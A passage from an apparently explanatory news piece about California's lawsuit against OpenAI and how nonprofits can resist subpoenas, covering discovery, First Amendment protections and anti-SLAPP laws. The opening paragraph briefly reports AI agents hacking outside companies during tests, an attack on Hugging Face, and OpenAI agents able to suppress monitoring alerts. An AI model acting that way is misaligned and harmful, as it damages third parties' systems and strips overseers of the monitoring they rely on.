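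OpenAI's complaint that the lawsuit singles it out has some basis, since Anthropic's models had also hacked outside companies during tests and California has not sued Anthropic. But the attack on Hugging Face was unusually serious, and prosecutors normally start with the worst case they know of. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, though 15 other states have told OpenAI in particular to preserve its records of the attack. Bonta built part of his case on OpenAI's disclosures, such as its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. If disclosure makes a company easier to sue, other developers may decide to publish less.

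Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit might produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other. The case would have to last long enough for that, and a settlement could end it first. Discovery would also let OpenAI subpoena outsiders again. It could seek documents from METR, Hugging Face or the safety researchers it dismissed in October, and some of those requests would be reasonable, because these organizations and researchers know a lot about the attack.

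### What protects outsiders, and what doesn't

A nonprofit that receives a subpoena in a federal lawsuit has several ways to resist it:

1. It can send a written objection, usually within 14 days. This is fairly cheap, and it suspends the duty to hand over documents until a judge orders otherwise.
2. It can ask a court to cancel the subpoena or narrow it. The court must do so if the burden is undue.
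3. It can argue that the demands are out of proportion to the needs of the case. In a copyright lawsuit, a judge refused OpenAI's request for a "broad swath" of material from a similar case against Meta, partly for this reason (Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight*).
4. If it has to hand something over, it can ask the judge to restrict who sees it and how they may use it.

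The last step matters because evidence from one lawsuit can be used in another. In May 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to give testimony from the Musk case to authors and publishers for their copyright lawsuits, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reported.

The First Amendment gives advocacy groups some further protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because exposed members had faced reprisals. A federal appeals court extended this protection to a political campaign's internal messages in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). The group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, and its opponent must then show that the material is highly relevant and not available elsewhere. Encode could have made a good argument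 for withholding its internal strategy on SB 53 and its donors' names. Its emails to a senator's office would have been harder to protect, since they went outside the group.

Many states also have laws against SLAPPs, or "strategic lawsuits against public participation", which are suits meant to silence people by burdening them with legal costs. If OpenAI had sued The Midas Project for defamation in a California court over *The OpenAI Files*, Johnston could have asked the judge to strike the claim at the start. OpenAI would then have had to show that it would probably win, and most evidence-gathering would have stopped while the judge decided. If OpenAI had failed, it would normally have had to pay Johnston's legal fees.

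But Johnston received a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit. California's law lets a judge strike claims against a defendant, but OpenAI had made no claim against him. There is no federal law of this kind, and state laws vary widely in strength, so a critic's protection can depend on where the company sues.

These laws would not have helped Bores against the advertisements either, because they apply only to lawsuits. If he had sued over a false advertisement, he would have had to prove that the network knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and the network could have used New York's anti-SLAPP law against him. California's law exempts cases that the attorney general brings on behalf of the public, so OpenAI cannot use it against Bonta.

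Money is the main limit on all these protections. Grimmelmann noted that fighting a subpoena can cost as much as complying with it, and suggested that OpenAI could have offered to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. If an outsider objects to a subpoena and a judge orders it to comply anyway, federal rules already require the judge to protect it from significant expense. But that order may come months after the outsider has had to find a lawyer.
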